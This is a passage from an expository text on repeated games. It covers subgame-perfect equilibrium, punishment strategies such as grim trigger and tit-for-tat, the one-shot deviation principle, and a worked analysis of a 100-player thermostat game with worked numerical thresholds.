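Ali accepts that repeated games can have many equilibria but objects to economists who avoid this by leaving repetition out of their models. If the real interaction is repeated, a unique prediction from a one-period model deserves little confidence. Ali would keep the repetition and select among the equilibria by a principle such as efficiency. Maximizing Ann and Bob's total payoff would select permanent cooperation. Requiring only that neither could do better without the other doing worse would leave many possibilities, including payoffs of 3.4 for Ann and 1.4 for Bob.

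## Subgame-perfect equilibrium and optimality after every history

Another way to narrow down the equilibria is to place stricter requirements on the strategies. In the proof of the Nash folk theorem, the punishers hold a deviator to her minmax payoff forever, no matter how much this lowers their own payoffs. Subgame-perfect equilibrium allows a threat only if no player could gain by abandoning it when the time came to carry it out.

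### Every history starts the same game again

Suppose Ann and Bob have played t periods and produced the history h. The rest of the game is called the subgame that starts at h. It is also infinitely repeated, with the same players, actions, stage payoffs and discount factor. Slantchev points out that subgames start only at the beginning of a period. Ann and Bob choose simultaneously, so no subgame starts between their choices.

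The past does not affect how the players rank the ways play could continue. After a t-period history h, Ann's discounted average payoff from the start is the sum of the weighted payoffs from the first t periods, which she can no longer change, and δᵗ times her continuation payoff. She therefore ranks the possible continuations as she would have ranked the same paths in period 0.

A strategy profile σ for the whole game also contains a profile σʰ for the subgame after each history h. After a further history h′, σʰ prescribes what σ prescribes after h followed by h′. Ali notes that each player's part of σʰ is itself a strategy of the original game. Dall'Ara, in *Handout*, states more generally that the strategy profiles of any two subgames can be matched one to one so that matched profiles give every player the same payoff. After any history, the players can therefore begin any equilibrium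 that they could have played from the start.

Finitely repeated games lack this property because, for example, only seven periods remain after the first three periods of a ten-period game. An infinitely repeated game would also lack it if the discount factor changed over time.

The subgames are identical, but the players can behave differently in them. Under mutual grim trigger, σʰ is mutual grim trigger if nobody has defected in h. If anyone has, σʰ is the profile in which both always defect.

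### The definition

Reinhard Selten introduced subgame-perfect equilibrium in 1965. A strategy profile σ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if σʰ is a Nash equilibrium for every history h. The table compares this with the Nash condition. As before, Uᵢ is player i's discounted average payoff and σ₋ᵢ is the list of the other players' strategies.

| | The inequality must hold for | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
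| Nash equilibrium | every player i and every strategy σ′ᵢ | Uᵢ(σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | **every history h**, every player i and every strategy σ′ᵢ | Uᵢ(σʰ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σʰ₋ᵢ) |

Subgame perfection adds to the Nash condition only the requirement that each player's strategy be optimal after every history h. The Nash condition is the special case in which h is the empty history, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. The Nash condition already guarantees optimality after histories that have positive probability when everyone follows the profile, so the added requirement matters only after histories that have probability zero.

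As in Nash equilibrium, only one player deviates at a time, and each player takes the others' strategies as given. After the history DC, for example, Bob's plan must be a best response to what Ann's strategy prescribes from then on, even though she has just departed from it.

In his Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, Selten (1994) defines a subgame-perfect equilibrium as one that "induces an equilibrium on every subgame". His infinite games end at random, like a repeated game in which δ is the probability of another period.

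### Threats that nobody would carry out

Selten arrived at the definition through a problem in economics. In the early 1960s he ran experiments on a market with a few competing firms, in which demand responds slowly to price changes. As he recalls in *Biographical*, the game was too difficult to analyse, so he solved a simplified version. He found an equilibrium that seemed natural, but the game had many others, so he defined subgame perfection to describe what distinguished his solution. When his article on the game appeared in 1965, he did not suspect that others would cite it almost exclusively for this definition.

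*A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* (Gul, 1997) illustrates the idea with two brothers. The older one has taken a toy from the younger, who threatens to complain to their parents unless he gets it back. If he complains, the parents will punish both boys, which is the worst outcome for each. In one Nash equilibrium, the older brother returns the toy because the younger would otherwise complain. The younger brother never has to carry out his threat, so planning to complain doesn't hurt him. But if the older brother kept the toy, complaining would make the younger one worse off, so subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium.

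van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, explains the objection as one about expectations. It is irrational to expect a rational player to carry out an action that is not in that player's interest, so a threat of such an action should not influence anyone.

The same problem can arise with grim trigger. Burkov and Chaib-draa alter their prisoner's dilemma so that mutual defection pays one player (call her Ann) 0 and the other (Bob) −2. Mutual cooperation still pays each player 2, a lone defector gets 3, and a lone cooperator gets −1. Mutual grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium if δ ≥ 1/3, because each player would then lose at least as much from the other's permanent defection as they would gain by defecting. But if Ann did defect, grim trigger would have Bob defect in every later period and get −2, when he could get −1 by cooperating. Ann would defect forever in either case, so Bob has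 no reason to accept the lower payoff, however patient he is.

Selten soon concluded that his definition did not solve the whole problem. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, a 1974 working paper published in a journal in 1975, he called his original use of the word "perfect" premature, renamed the 1965 concept "subgame perfect" and proposed a stricter one.

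According to Gul, the main idea of the stricter concept, now known as trembling-hand perfection, is to keep only equilibria that are limits of equilibria in which players make mistakes with very small probabilities. If the older brother might keep the toy by mistake, the younger brother's plan to complain lowers his own expected payoff, however unlikely the mistake. In a repeated game, such mistakes give every history a positive probability.

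The 1974 paper explains that subgame perfection does not resolve every difficulty in the unreached parts of a game. Some arise when actions are hidden, because a player who cannot tell two situations apart may not be at the start of a subgame in either. In the repeated games considered here, everyone observes all past actions, so the 1965 definition applies after every history.

### Grim trigger and naive grim trigger

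Mutual grim trigger produces only two continuation profiles, so subgame perfection is easy to check. If nobody has defected, the continuation is mutual grim trigger, which is a Nash equilibrium exactly when δ ≥ 1/3. If anyone has defected, both players always defect from then on, which is a Nash equilibrium for every δ. Mutual grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when δ ≥ 1/3.

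Bob's threat is credible because Ann's strategy also has her defect forever once she has defected. If she will defect in every period, Bob can do no better than to defect too, and the same is true for her.

Mutual naive grim trigger has the same path of play and the same Nash threshold, but it is not subgame-perfect for any δ. Suppose Ann has just defected alone. Bob's strategy prescribes defection forever. Ann's strategy ignores her own defection, and Bob has always cooperated, so it prescribes cooperation. If she follows it, she gets −1 in the next period and 1 in every later one, for a continuation payoff of −(1−δ) + δ = 2δ − 1. Defecting at once would give her 1, which is higher by 2(1−δ), a positive amount for every δ below 1. Slantchev finds the same flaw with other payoffs and calls the strategy naive for this reason.

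Ann's loss is small if she is patient (0.2 when δ = 0.9). Bob's instructions after Ann's defection have a larger flaw. Ann's strategy has her cooperate for as long as he does, so he could still have permanent cooperation. If he punishes her, he gets 4 once and 1 afterwards, which is worth 4 − 3δ. If he overlooks her defection and cooperates forever, he gets 3. He would rather overlook it whenever δ is above 1/3, so the patience that deters Ann from defecting also gives Bob a reason not to punish her. With δ = 0.9, punishing her would give him 1.3 instead of 3.

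Grim trigger and naive grim trigger are behaviourally equivalent, so they have identical payoffs in the game's normal form, which lists the payoffs from every combination of complete strategies. But when δ ≥ 1/3, mutual grim trigger is subgame-perfect and mutual naive grim trigger is not. This illustrates the general point in Selten's 1974 paper that the normal form does not contain enough information to determine whether an equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

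### Tit-for-tat

Mutual tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/3, but Ali asks students to prove that it is not subgame-perfect for any δ. Subgame perfection fails after one player has defected alone.

Suppose Ann was that player. Each player now copies the other's last action, so Bob defects and Ann cooperates. In the next period they exchange roles, and they go on taking turns. Bob's continuation payoff is the value of the stream 4, −1, 4, −1 and so on, which is (4−δ)/(1+δ). If he cooperated once instead and then returned to tit-for-tat, both would cooperate forever and he would get 3. He therefore carries out the punishment only if

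(4−δ)/(1+δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≤ 1/4.

Ann's continuation payoff is the value of −1, 4, −1, 4 and so on, which is (4δ−1)/(1+δ). If she defected again and then returned to tit-for-tat, both would defect forever and she would get 1. She therefore accepts the punishment only if

(4δ−1)/(1+δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 2/3.

No discount factor satisfies both conditions. The table shows the continuation payoffs for three values of δ.

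| δ | Bob punishes | Bob cooperates instead | Ann accepts | Ann defects instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.17 | 3 | −0.17 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 3 | 1.37 | 1 |

If the players are impatient, Bob would punish Ann for the immediate payoff of 4, but Ann would not accept a payoff of −1 to restore cooperation. If they are patient, Ann would accept it, but Bob would rather restore cooperation at once than punish her. For δ between 1/4 and 2/3, both would depart from tit-for-tat.

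Whenever mutual tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium, δ is at least 1/3, so the punisher would gain by forgiving a lone defection.

### The one-shot deviation principle

To show that a profile is not subgame-perfect, it is enough to find one profitable deviation after one history. Showing that a profile is subgame-perfect seems much harder, because there are infinitely many histories and infinitely many alternative strategies after each. The one-shot deviation principle reduces the work:

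A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player has a profitable one-shot deviation after any history.

Ali emphasises that the test compares the deviator's payoffs from the changed action onward, not from the start of the game, so a change can be profitable even after a history that never occurs.

One direction of the principle follows from the definition. A profitable one-shot deviation after a history h is a profitable deviation in the subgame that starts after h, so σʰ is not a Nash equilibrium.

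For the other direction, suppose σ is not subgame-perfect. Then after some history h, some player, say Ann, can raise her continuation payoff by g > 0 if she switches to another strategy. Period 0 is the first period after h. The new strategy may change Ann's actions in infinitely many periods. The proof first reduces these to finitely many periods and then finds a single change that is profitable by itself.

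**Step 1** is to shorten the deviation. Let M be the gap between Ann's highest and lowest stage payoffs, and let T be large enough that δᵀM is less than g. Suppose Ann follows the new strategy for T periods and then returns to her original one. Her payoffs in the first T periods are the same as under the full deviation. Later periods have a total weight of δᵀ, so returning lowers her payoff by at most δᵀM. This is less than g, so the shortened deviation is still profitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, M is 5. If δ = 0.9 and the full deviation gains 0.1, Ann can return after 38 periods and still gain.

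**Step 2: Working backward.** The last period in which the shortened deviation can change Ann's action is T − 1. If it changes her action after any history leading to this period, that change is a one-shot deviation, because she follows her original strategy from the next period on. If any such change raises her continuation payoff, the proof is complete.

If none of the changes in period T − 1 is profitable, we can undo them all without lowering Ann's payoff. The remaining deviation is still profitable and changes her actions only in periods before T − 1. We then repeat the check for period T − 2 and continue back toward period 0. At some point we must find a profitable one-shot deviation. Otherwise we would undo every change and return to Ann's original strategy, contradicting the fact that each step leaves a strategy with a higher payoff than the original.

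Ali's proof has the same two steps but follows a single path of play, so it covers only pure strategies. Checking all the histories before each period extends the argument to strategies that prescribe lotteries over actions.

Step 1 relies on continuity at infinity, which Dall'Ara notes holds if players discount and the stage payoffs are bounded. Without it, the principle can fail. Suppose both players cooperate after every history and care only about the limit of their average payoffs. If Ann deviates once, only that period's payoff changes, so her long-run average stays at 3. No one-shot deviation is profitable after any history, but defecting forever would raise her average to 4.

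### Why the proof needs histories off the path

A player's first departure from a pure strategy takes play off the path, so any later changes in her deviation occur after off-path histories. Step 2 starts with the last of these changes, which may be the profitable one.

In the earlier example, Ann always defects, and Bob cooperates from period 2 onward only if she cooperated in both periods 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, she would gain by cooperating in those two periods and then defecting forever.

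The last change in this deviation is Ann's cooperation in period 1, after the history CD. Cooperating once more gives her −1 followed by 4 forever, a continuation payoff of 3.5, while the defection prescribed by her original strategy would give her 1. Cooperating after CD is therefore a profitable one-shot deviation, but CD is off the path because Ann's strategy prescribes defection in period 0. Checking for one-shot deviations only at histories on the path therefore cannot establish even a Nash equilibrium.

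### Checking strategies with the principle

If finite machines can carry out the players' strategies, the principle requires only finitely many comparisons. Histories that lead to the same combination of machine states have the same continuation, so it is enough to compare each player's prescribed action with each alternative once for each combination.

For mutual tit-for-tat, only the last outcome matters, so there are four cases. The table gives Ann's side of each, and Bob's is symmetric.

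| Last outcome | Prescribed action | Payoff from following | Payoff from a one-shot deviation | Ann follows if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | 3 | (4−δ)/(1+δ) | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| CD | D | (4−δ)/(1+δ) | 3 | δ ≤ 1/4 |
| DC | C | (4δ−1)/(1+δ) | 1 | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| DD | D | 1 | (4δ−1)/(1+δ) | δ ≤ 2/3 |

Bob will cooperate next after both CC and CD, so Ann faces the same choice in both cases. Tit-for-tat has her cooperate after CC and defect after CD, and both can be optimal only if she is indifferent. The same is true after DC and DD, when Bob will defect next. But Ann is indifferent only at δ = 1/4 in the first pair of cases and only at δ = 2/3 in the second, so no δ makes tit-for-tat optimal after all four.

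In some other prisoner's dilemmas, both indifferences occur at the same δ. Let T, R, P and S again be the payoffs for a lone defector, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and a lone cooperator. The conditions for indifference are (T+δS)/(1+δ) = R and (S+δT)/(1+δ) = P. Adding them gives T + S = R + P. Ann and Bob's payoffs do not satisfy this equation, because T + S is 3 and R + P is 4. Burkov and Chaib-draa's original prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, does satisfy it, and mutual tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect there only at δ = 1/3. In Slantchev's game, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is subgame-perfect only at δ = 1/2.

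Other strategies can forgive a defection and still be subgame-perfect over a wide range of discount factors. Slantchev describes one called limited retaliation. Both players cooperate until someone defects, then both defect for k periods, and then they cooperate again, whatever happened during the punishment.

During the punishment, a player who cooperates loses 2 immediately and does not affect later play, so no one-shot deviation is profitable. In the cooperative phase, a player who defects gets 4 once, 1 for k periods and 3 from then on. This is unprofitable if

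4 − 3δ + 2δᵏ⁺¹ ≤ 3.

For Ann and Bob, a one-period punishment is enough if δ ≥ 1/2, and a two-period punishment is enough if δ is at least about 0.37. As the punishment gets longer, the threshold approaches the 1/3 required for grim trigger. In Slantchev's game, a one-period punishment is not enough for any δ below 1, because a defector gains 1 now and loses only 1 in the next period. With a two-period punishment, the threshold is about 0.62.

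Limited retaliation can be subgame perfect when tit-for-tat is not, because the punisher cannot restore cooperation early. Under tit-for-tat, Bob can end the punishment by cooperating, because Ann is also about to cooperate. Under limited retaliation, Ann defects for all k periods, so Bob's best response is to defect too.

Pavlov, another strategy on Slantchev's list, starts by cooperating. It then cooperates if both players took the same action in the previous period and defects otherwise. After a lone defection, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. A player who cooperated during the punishment would get −1 instead of 1 and prolong the punishment by a period. For Ann and Bob, mutual Pavlov is therefore subgame-perfect exactly when δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for a one-period punishment under limited retaliation.

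## A worked comparison with one hundred players and a shared thermostat

Threats of punishment can sustain cooperation, but they can also sustain outcomes that every player dislikes. *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (jessicata, 2023) gives an extreme example in a dialogue. One character wants to punish people who made a good outcome from advanced AI less likely, and the other responds by describing a game in which punishment turns out very badly.

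Every ten seconds, 100 prisoners each set a dial anywhere from 30 to 100. The average of their settings is the temperature, in degrees Celsius, until they choose again. Everyone wants it as low as possible, but in the equilibrium, everyone chooses 99 forever. Many readers found this confusing, and a follow-up post, *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, goes through the argument again.

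Let each player's stage payoff be minus the temperature. Moving one dial by a degree changes the temperature by 0.01 degrees, whatever the others do, so a player who goes from 99 to 30 cools the room by 0.69 degrees. A setting of 30 therefore strictly dominates every other, and the only stage-game equilibrium is for everyone to choose 30.

Players prefer lower temperatures, so the others harm a player most by all choosing 100. Her best reply is still 30, which makes the temperature (99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3. This is the minmax level, and no Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player a discounted average temperature above it. A deviation is unprofitable if it leads to a discounted average temperature at least as high as following the profile would.

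### Punishing forever

The follow-up post uses a threat like grim trigger. Everyone chooses 99 until somebody doesn't, and then everyone chooses 100 forever.

Suppose one prisoner, Dana, considers undercutting the others. Her best choice is 30, which brings the temperature down to (99 × 99 + 30)/100 = 98.31 for one period. The others then choose 100 forever. Dana does best to stay at 30, so the temperature is 99.3 from then on. Her discounted average is

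98.31(1−δ) + 99.3δ = 98.31 + 0.99δ.

This is at least 99 when δ ≥ 0.69/0.99, or about 0.697, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium for these values of δ. Checking only one-shot deviations on the path would give a threshold of 0.69/1.69, or about 0.41, which is too low. That check assumes Dana returns to her strategy after undercutting and chooses 100 along with everyone else, which makes the later temperature 100 instead of 99.3.

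The profile is not subgame-perfect for any δ, because a player can gain by deviating once the punishment has begun. The others will choose 100 forever whatever she does, so by choosing 30 she lowers the temperature from 100 to 99.3 and loses nothing later.

A commenter on the follow-up post objected that the profile could not even be a Nash equilibrium, because a player would do better by planning to choose 30 after someone else deviates. The author replied that this plan gives the same payoff as the original one, because nobody else deviates.

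### Punishing for one round

jessicata's own rule is milder. There is a target setting, which starts at 99. If anyone chooses less than the target, the next target is 100. Otherwise it is 99. A single undercut therefore leads to one round at 100, but anyone who undercuts during that round causes another.

The Nash condition requires that Dana cannot gain by changing her strategy while the other 99 stay fixed. She faces two states, a target of 99 and a target of 100. If she undercuts only when the target is 99, the temperature alternates between 98.31 and 100, which is unprofitable when δ ≥ 0.69. If she always undercuts, she gets 98.31 once and 99.3 forever after, as under the permanent punishment. The Nash threshold is therefore again about 0.697.

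Subgame perfection also requires the players to carry out the punishment. By the one-shot deviation principle, it is enough to check a single undercut at each target:

- At a target of 99, undercutting lowers the current temperature by 0.69 and raises the next one from 99 to 100. It is unprofitable if δ ≥ 0.69.
- At a target of 100, undercutting lowers the current temperature by 0.70 and again raises the next one from 99 to 100. It is unprofitable if δ ≥ 0.70.

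The profile is therefore subgame-perfect exactly when δ ≥ 0.70. This requires little patience when rounds last ten seconds. A player with δ = 0.7 gives a degree of heat half a minute from now about a third of the weight of a degree now.

Another commenter on *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* argued that the example cannot be subgame-perfect because nobody has a reason to punish, and that punishing non-punishers won't help because no punishment can push a player above 99.3. This is correct for the permanent punishment but not for the one-round rule. A player who takes part in the one-round punishment expects 100 now and 99 afterwards, a discounted average of 100 − δ. If she refuses forever, she gets 99.3. Refusing is better for her only when 100 − δ is higher than 99.3, which means δ < 0.7.

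Players benefit from taking part in the punishment because it ends only if everyone does. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the same incentive for competing firms that use "carrot and stick" strategies. The firms accept a costly punishment because failing to punish would prolong it and delay the reward. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, generalizes this idea by describing a strategy profile as an initial path and a punishment path for every deviation, including deviations from an earlier punishment.

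### Which temperatures are possible

Only one of the two rules is subgame-perfect, but both produce the same temperature. A separate question is whether subgame perfection rules out any temperatures that the Nash condition allows.

Suppose everyone chooses the same setting c in every period. Undercutting lowers the temperature by (c − 30)/100 once, and the harshest possible punishment holds the player to 99.3 afterwards. A Nash equilibrium can sustain c if

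(1−δ)(c − 30)/100 ≤ δ(99.3 − c), or δ ≥ (c − 30)/(99(100 − c)).

For c = 99, this gives 69/99 again.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium can use the same threat if some subgame-perfect profile has a discounted average of exactly 99.3. If the dials can stop at fractions of a degree, there is such a profile whenever δ ≥ 0.01:

- Everyone chooses 100 once.
- Everyone then chooses c* = 100 − 0.7/δ forever.
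- After any deviation, everyone starts again from the beginning.

The discounted average is 100(1−δ) + δc* = 100 − 0.7 = 99.3. The condition δ ≥ 0.01 ensures that c* is at least 30, the lowest setting on the dial. With δ = 0.5, for example, the players choose 100 once and 98.6 from then on.

To check that this is subgame-perfect, first consider the case where everyone is supposed to choose 100. Dana can get 99.3 now by choosing 30, but the profile then restarts and she averages 99.3 from then on. Her discounted average is 99.3 whether or not she deviates, so she doesn't gain.

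Now consider the case where everyone is supposed to choose c*. Undercutting lowers the current temperature by (c* − 30)/100 but raises the later average from c* to 99.3. Since 99.3 − c* = 0.7(1−δ)/δ, the weighted later loss is 0.7(1−δ). The weighted immediate gain is (1−δ)(c* − 30)/100, which is never larger than the loss because c* is at most 100. No one-shot deviation is profitable after any history.

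Players can therefore use this profile to punish a deviation by one player from any path that a Nash equilibrium can produce. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* proves that such a substitution always works. When δ ≥ 0.01, subgame perfection excludes no payoff in the thermostat game. The small gap between 0.697 and 0.70 also disappears, because it came from jessicata's rule, not the temperature of 99.

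The same article constructs a similar punishment for two players with identical payoffs. The players start with a bad outcome, then either move permanently to one that gives both more than the minmax payoff or start again. The probability of moving is chosen so that each player gets exactly the minmax payoff on average. *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) gives a "stick-and-carrot" description of the harshest symmetric punishments among competing firms, according to a summary of the paper.

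With three or more players, identical payoffs can make deviations hard to punish. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) explain in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* that players will punish a deviator only if refusing would leave them with a worse future than complying. This can be impossible to arrange when the punisher and the deviator have the same payoffs. In a three-player example from Fudenberg and Maskin, this problem makes some of the folk theorem's payoffs unattainable in subgame-perfect equilibrium, however patient the players are. The thermostat game avoids the problem because setting every dial to 100 holds all the players to their minmax level at once. Abreu and colleagues note that the folk theorem holds in symmetric games with this property without any condition on the feasible payoffs.

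### Very impatient players

Below δ = 0.01, the only subgame-perfect outcome is that everyone always chooses 30. To prove this, let 30 + h be the least upper bound on the discounted average temperature across all subgame-perfect equilibria. For any such equilibrium, let T be the temperature in the first period and 30 + k the discounted average from the second period on.

A player who is supposed to choose x could choose 30 instead and lower the first temperature by (x − 30)/100. Whatever follows must also be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so its average is at most 30 + h. The player has no reason to deviate only if

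(1−δ)(x − 30)/100 ≤ δ(h − k).

Adding up this condition for all 100 players gives

(1−δ)(T − 30) ≤ 100δ(h − k).

The discounted average of the whole equilibrium exceeds 30 by (1−δ)(T − 30) + δk. By the inequality, this is at most 100δh − 99δk, which is at most 100δh because k cannot be negative. This bound holds for every subgame-perfect equilibrium, so h ≤ 100δh. If δ is below 0.01, h must be zero. The argument also covers players who randomise, with expected values in place of x, T and k.

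The Nash condition still allows higher temperatures. Suppose δ = 0.005 and everyone chooses 50, with the threat of 100 forever. If Dana undercuts, she gets 49.8 once and 99.3 afterwards, so her discounted average is

0.995 × 49.8 + 0.005 × 99.3 ≈ 50.05.

This is slightly worse than 50, so she doesn't deviate, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. But no one this impatient would carry out the threat. A punisher who chooses 100 instead of 30 raises the current temperature by 0.7 degrees, a weighted loss of 0.995 × 0.7 ≈ 0.70. Even if her choice could change every later temperature from 100 to 30, she would gain only 0.005 × 70 = 0.35.

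| Constant temperature | Nash outcome from δ = | Subgame-perfect outcome from δ = |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Any δ | Any δ |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 80 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 99 | 0.697 | 0.697 |

### Turning the dials one at a time

The bad subgame-perfect equilibria depend on everyone moving at the same time. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996) studies games in which the players have identical payoffs but only one can change their action in each period. If the players are patient enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them almost the best possible payoff. *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games* (Yoon, 2003) extends this result to any number of players who move in a fixed order and choose from a continuous range, which covers 100 people taking turns at their dials.

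The proof starts with every dial at 30. Let w be the highest discounted average temperature that can follow in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The next player to move can leave her dial alone. She then gets 30 now and at most w afterwards, because the player after her faces the same situation. Her equilibrium average therefore cannot exceed 30(1−δ) + δw. Since this holds for every equilibrium, w ≤ 30(1−δ) + δw, which means that w is at most 30 and the dials stay at 30 once they are all there.

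If only one dial is high, its owner will lower it, knowing that the temperature will then stay at 30. If two are high, either owner can lower hers and expect the other to follow. If the players are patient, the same reasoning extends to any number of high dials. When everyone moves at once, nobody can lead the others by lowering a dial first.

The Nash condition does not rule out 99 even when the players take turns. Suppose each player threatens to turn her dial to 100 at her next turn if anyone undercuts. Dana could lower the temperature to 98.31, but each of the other 99 players would then raise it by 0.01. It would be back at 99 after 69 moves and reach 99.3 after all 99. If Dana is patient enough, the permanent increase outweighs the temporary relief. The choice between the two conditions therefore makes a difference of up to about 69 degrees when patient players take turns, but no difference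 when they move simultaneously.

### Two players who deviate together

A common objection to the example is that two prisoners could easily break the equilibrium. If two of them choose 30 forever, the temperature is 97.62 in the first period. Even if the other 98 then choose 100 forever, it rises only to (98 × 100 + 2 × 30)/100 = 98.6. Both prisoners are better off than at 99, whatever their discount factor. Neither would want to return to the rule, because the other's low setting would keep the punishment going.

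All this is true, but the Nash condition was never meant to rule out joint deviations. Abreu and colleagues point out that its refinements also need to deter only deviations by a single player.

Strong Nash equilibrium requires that no group of players can make every member better off by changing their strategies together. In the thermostat game, no profile with a discounted average temperature above 30 meets this requirement, because all 100 players would gain by switching to 30. The profile in which everyone always chooses 30 is a strong Nash equilibrium, because no group can lower the temperature any further.

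Many games have no strong Nash equilibrium, so the stronger condition cannot replace Nash equilibrium in general. The one-period prisoner's dilemma has none, because Ann and Bob would both gain by switching together from defection to cooperation. In the repeated game, mutual grim trigger is a strong Nash equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/3, because no joint change could give both players more than 3.

It also takes more deviators to improve permanently on a milder equilibrium. If m players choose 30 and the rest punish them with 100, the temperature is 100 − 0.7m, so it takes two players to improve on 99, 29 to improve on 80, and 72 to improve on 50.

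Players might also agree to call off a punishment after someone has deviated. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that a subgame-perfect threat may be implausible if carrying it out hurts the punishers, because the players could renegotiate. They call a set of subgame-perfect equilibria weakly renegotiation-proof if it contains all their continuation equilibria and no equilibrium in the set is better for every player than another.

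This leaves only 30 in the thermostat game. Everyone feels the same temperature, so if two equilibria in the set had different averages, everyone would prefer the cooler one. All continuations must therefore have the same average. Undercutting can't be punished with a hotter future, so each player chooses 30.

### A player who never gives in

Another objection concerns a player who chooses 30 in every round and ignores the punishment. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* points out that under jessicata's rule, the target would then stay at 100. The other players could also choose 30 without raising the next target, so they all would.

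The other players' reasoning is correct if they know that Dana will never choose anything else, but they would then be replying to a different strategy from the one the profile assigns her. If they stick to their own strategies, she gets 99.3 in the long run instead of 99, so if she is patient enough, she has no reason to switch to that strategy. The Nash condition requires only that she cannot gain by deviating while the others follow the profile. It does not test whether the others' plans remain sensible once she has abandoned hers.

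Subgame perfection does not test this either. Under it, the others expect Dana to return to the profile in the next round, however often she has chosen 30. A real group would probably learn from her record that she won't, and Dana might then gain by being stubborn. If just one other player joined her, the temperature would fall to 98.6.

The post also proposes a rule that can withstand up to m stubborn players. The target starts at 99 − m and rises by one degree for each player who missed it in the previous round, up to a maximum of 100. With m = 10, everyone starts at 89. If ten players always choose 30, the target rises to 99 for the other 90, and the temperature settles at 92.1. If an eleventh player joined the ten, the temperature would fall to 91.41 for one round, but the target would then rise to 100 and the temperature would stay at 92.3. She gains nothing by joining if δ is at least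 about 0.78.

This works only for m below about 30. With 30 stubborn players, only 70 follow the target, so raising the target by one degree heats the room by 0.7 degrees. That only just cancels what one player can gain by moving her dial from 100 to 30. The rule is also less severe when nobody is stubborn, since the players then stay at 99 − m.

### Where the expectations come from

The strongest objection is that nothing explains why 100 people would come to expect this behaviour from each other. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* leaves the question open and suggests that it belongs partly to behavioural economics and sociology. The Nash condition is not meant to explain how players form these expectations, but anyone who uses the equilibrium to predict behaviour needs an explanation.

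One commenter on that post ran a simulation in which each agent started with one of four strategies at random: always 30, always 100, a random setting every time, or the punishing strategy. At each step, an agent kept its strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise chose again, with a higher chance of picking strategies that had earned more. In all ten runs, every agent ended up choosing 30 within 10,000 steps.

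This is some evidence that agents who learn by trial and error would not drift into the bad equilibrium. It does not show that they would leave it, because the simulation did not start there. Another commenter asked how long an escape would take, and the first commenter explained how to change the code but gave no result. Escape would probably be easy in this design, since about one agent in eight reconsiders at each step. In a group of 100, several would often switch at once, and the Nash condition only rules out gains from deviating alone.

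Another commenter suggested how such a norm could arise. Perhaps the room was once freezing, so a high setting helped everyone and people had good reason to punish low ones. If the room then warmed slowly and the prisoners couldn't discuss it, the punishments might outlast their purpose. The commenter compared this to old taboos against actions that science has since shown to be harmless, where even talking about the action brings punishment.

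In jessicata's dialogue, the game serves as an argument against punishment in general. It is a poor example for that purpose because the best outcome, everyone choosing 30, is already an equilibrium of the stage game. That outcome needs no threats, so punishment can only help sustain something worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Ann and Bob cannot sustain cooperation without some threat of a worse future.

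## When the two conditions allow the same payoffs

A Nash equilibrium that is not subgame-perfect can give the players the same payoffs as one that is. For example, mutual naive grim trigger is not subgame-perfect for any δ, but it gives Ann and Bob 3 each. Mutual grim trigger gives them the same payoffs and is subgame-perfect when δ ≥ 1/3. To find out whether subgame perfection rules out a payoff, we therefore have to check all the profiles that could produce it.

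### Replacing the threats

*Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, which Fudenberg and Maskin published in 1990, contains a lemma that settles the matter for many games:

If, for a given discount factor δ, each player has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives them exactly their minmax payoff, then the Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff sets are the same.

Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so only the other direction needs a proof. Take any Nash equilibrium σ. The players follow σ as long as everyone takes actions that have positive probability under it. If a single player takes any other action, they switch to the subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives that player the minmax payoff m. If several players do so in the same period, they all continue as if no one had deviated.

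This new profile has the same path as σ and therefore the same payoffs. Suppose nobody has deviated yet, and Ann could get d in the current period by deviating. Since σ is a Nash equilibrium, following it gives her at least (1−δ)d + δm, by the argument behind the path inequality. Deviating under the new profile gives her exactly that amount, so she does not gain. After a deviation, the players follow a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so nobody gains by deviating then either.

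In the prisoner's dilemma, the lemma applies at every δ. Always defecting is subgame-perfect and gives both players their minmax payoff of 1. So any Nash equilibrium path is also the path of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both players defect forever after a deviation. This covers the path of mutual tit-for-tat and the five-period cycle that gives Ann about 3.4 and Bob about 1.4. Manea notes that in such a game, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give sufficiently patient players any feasible payoffs strictly above their minmax payoffs.

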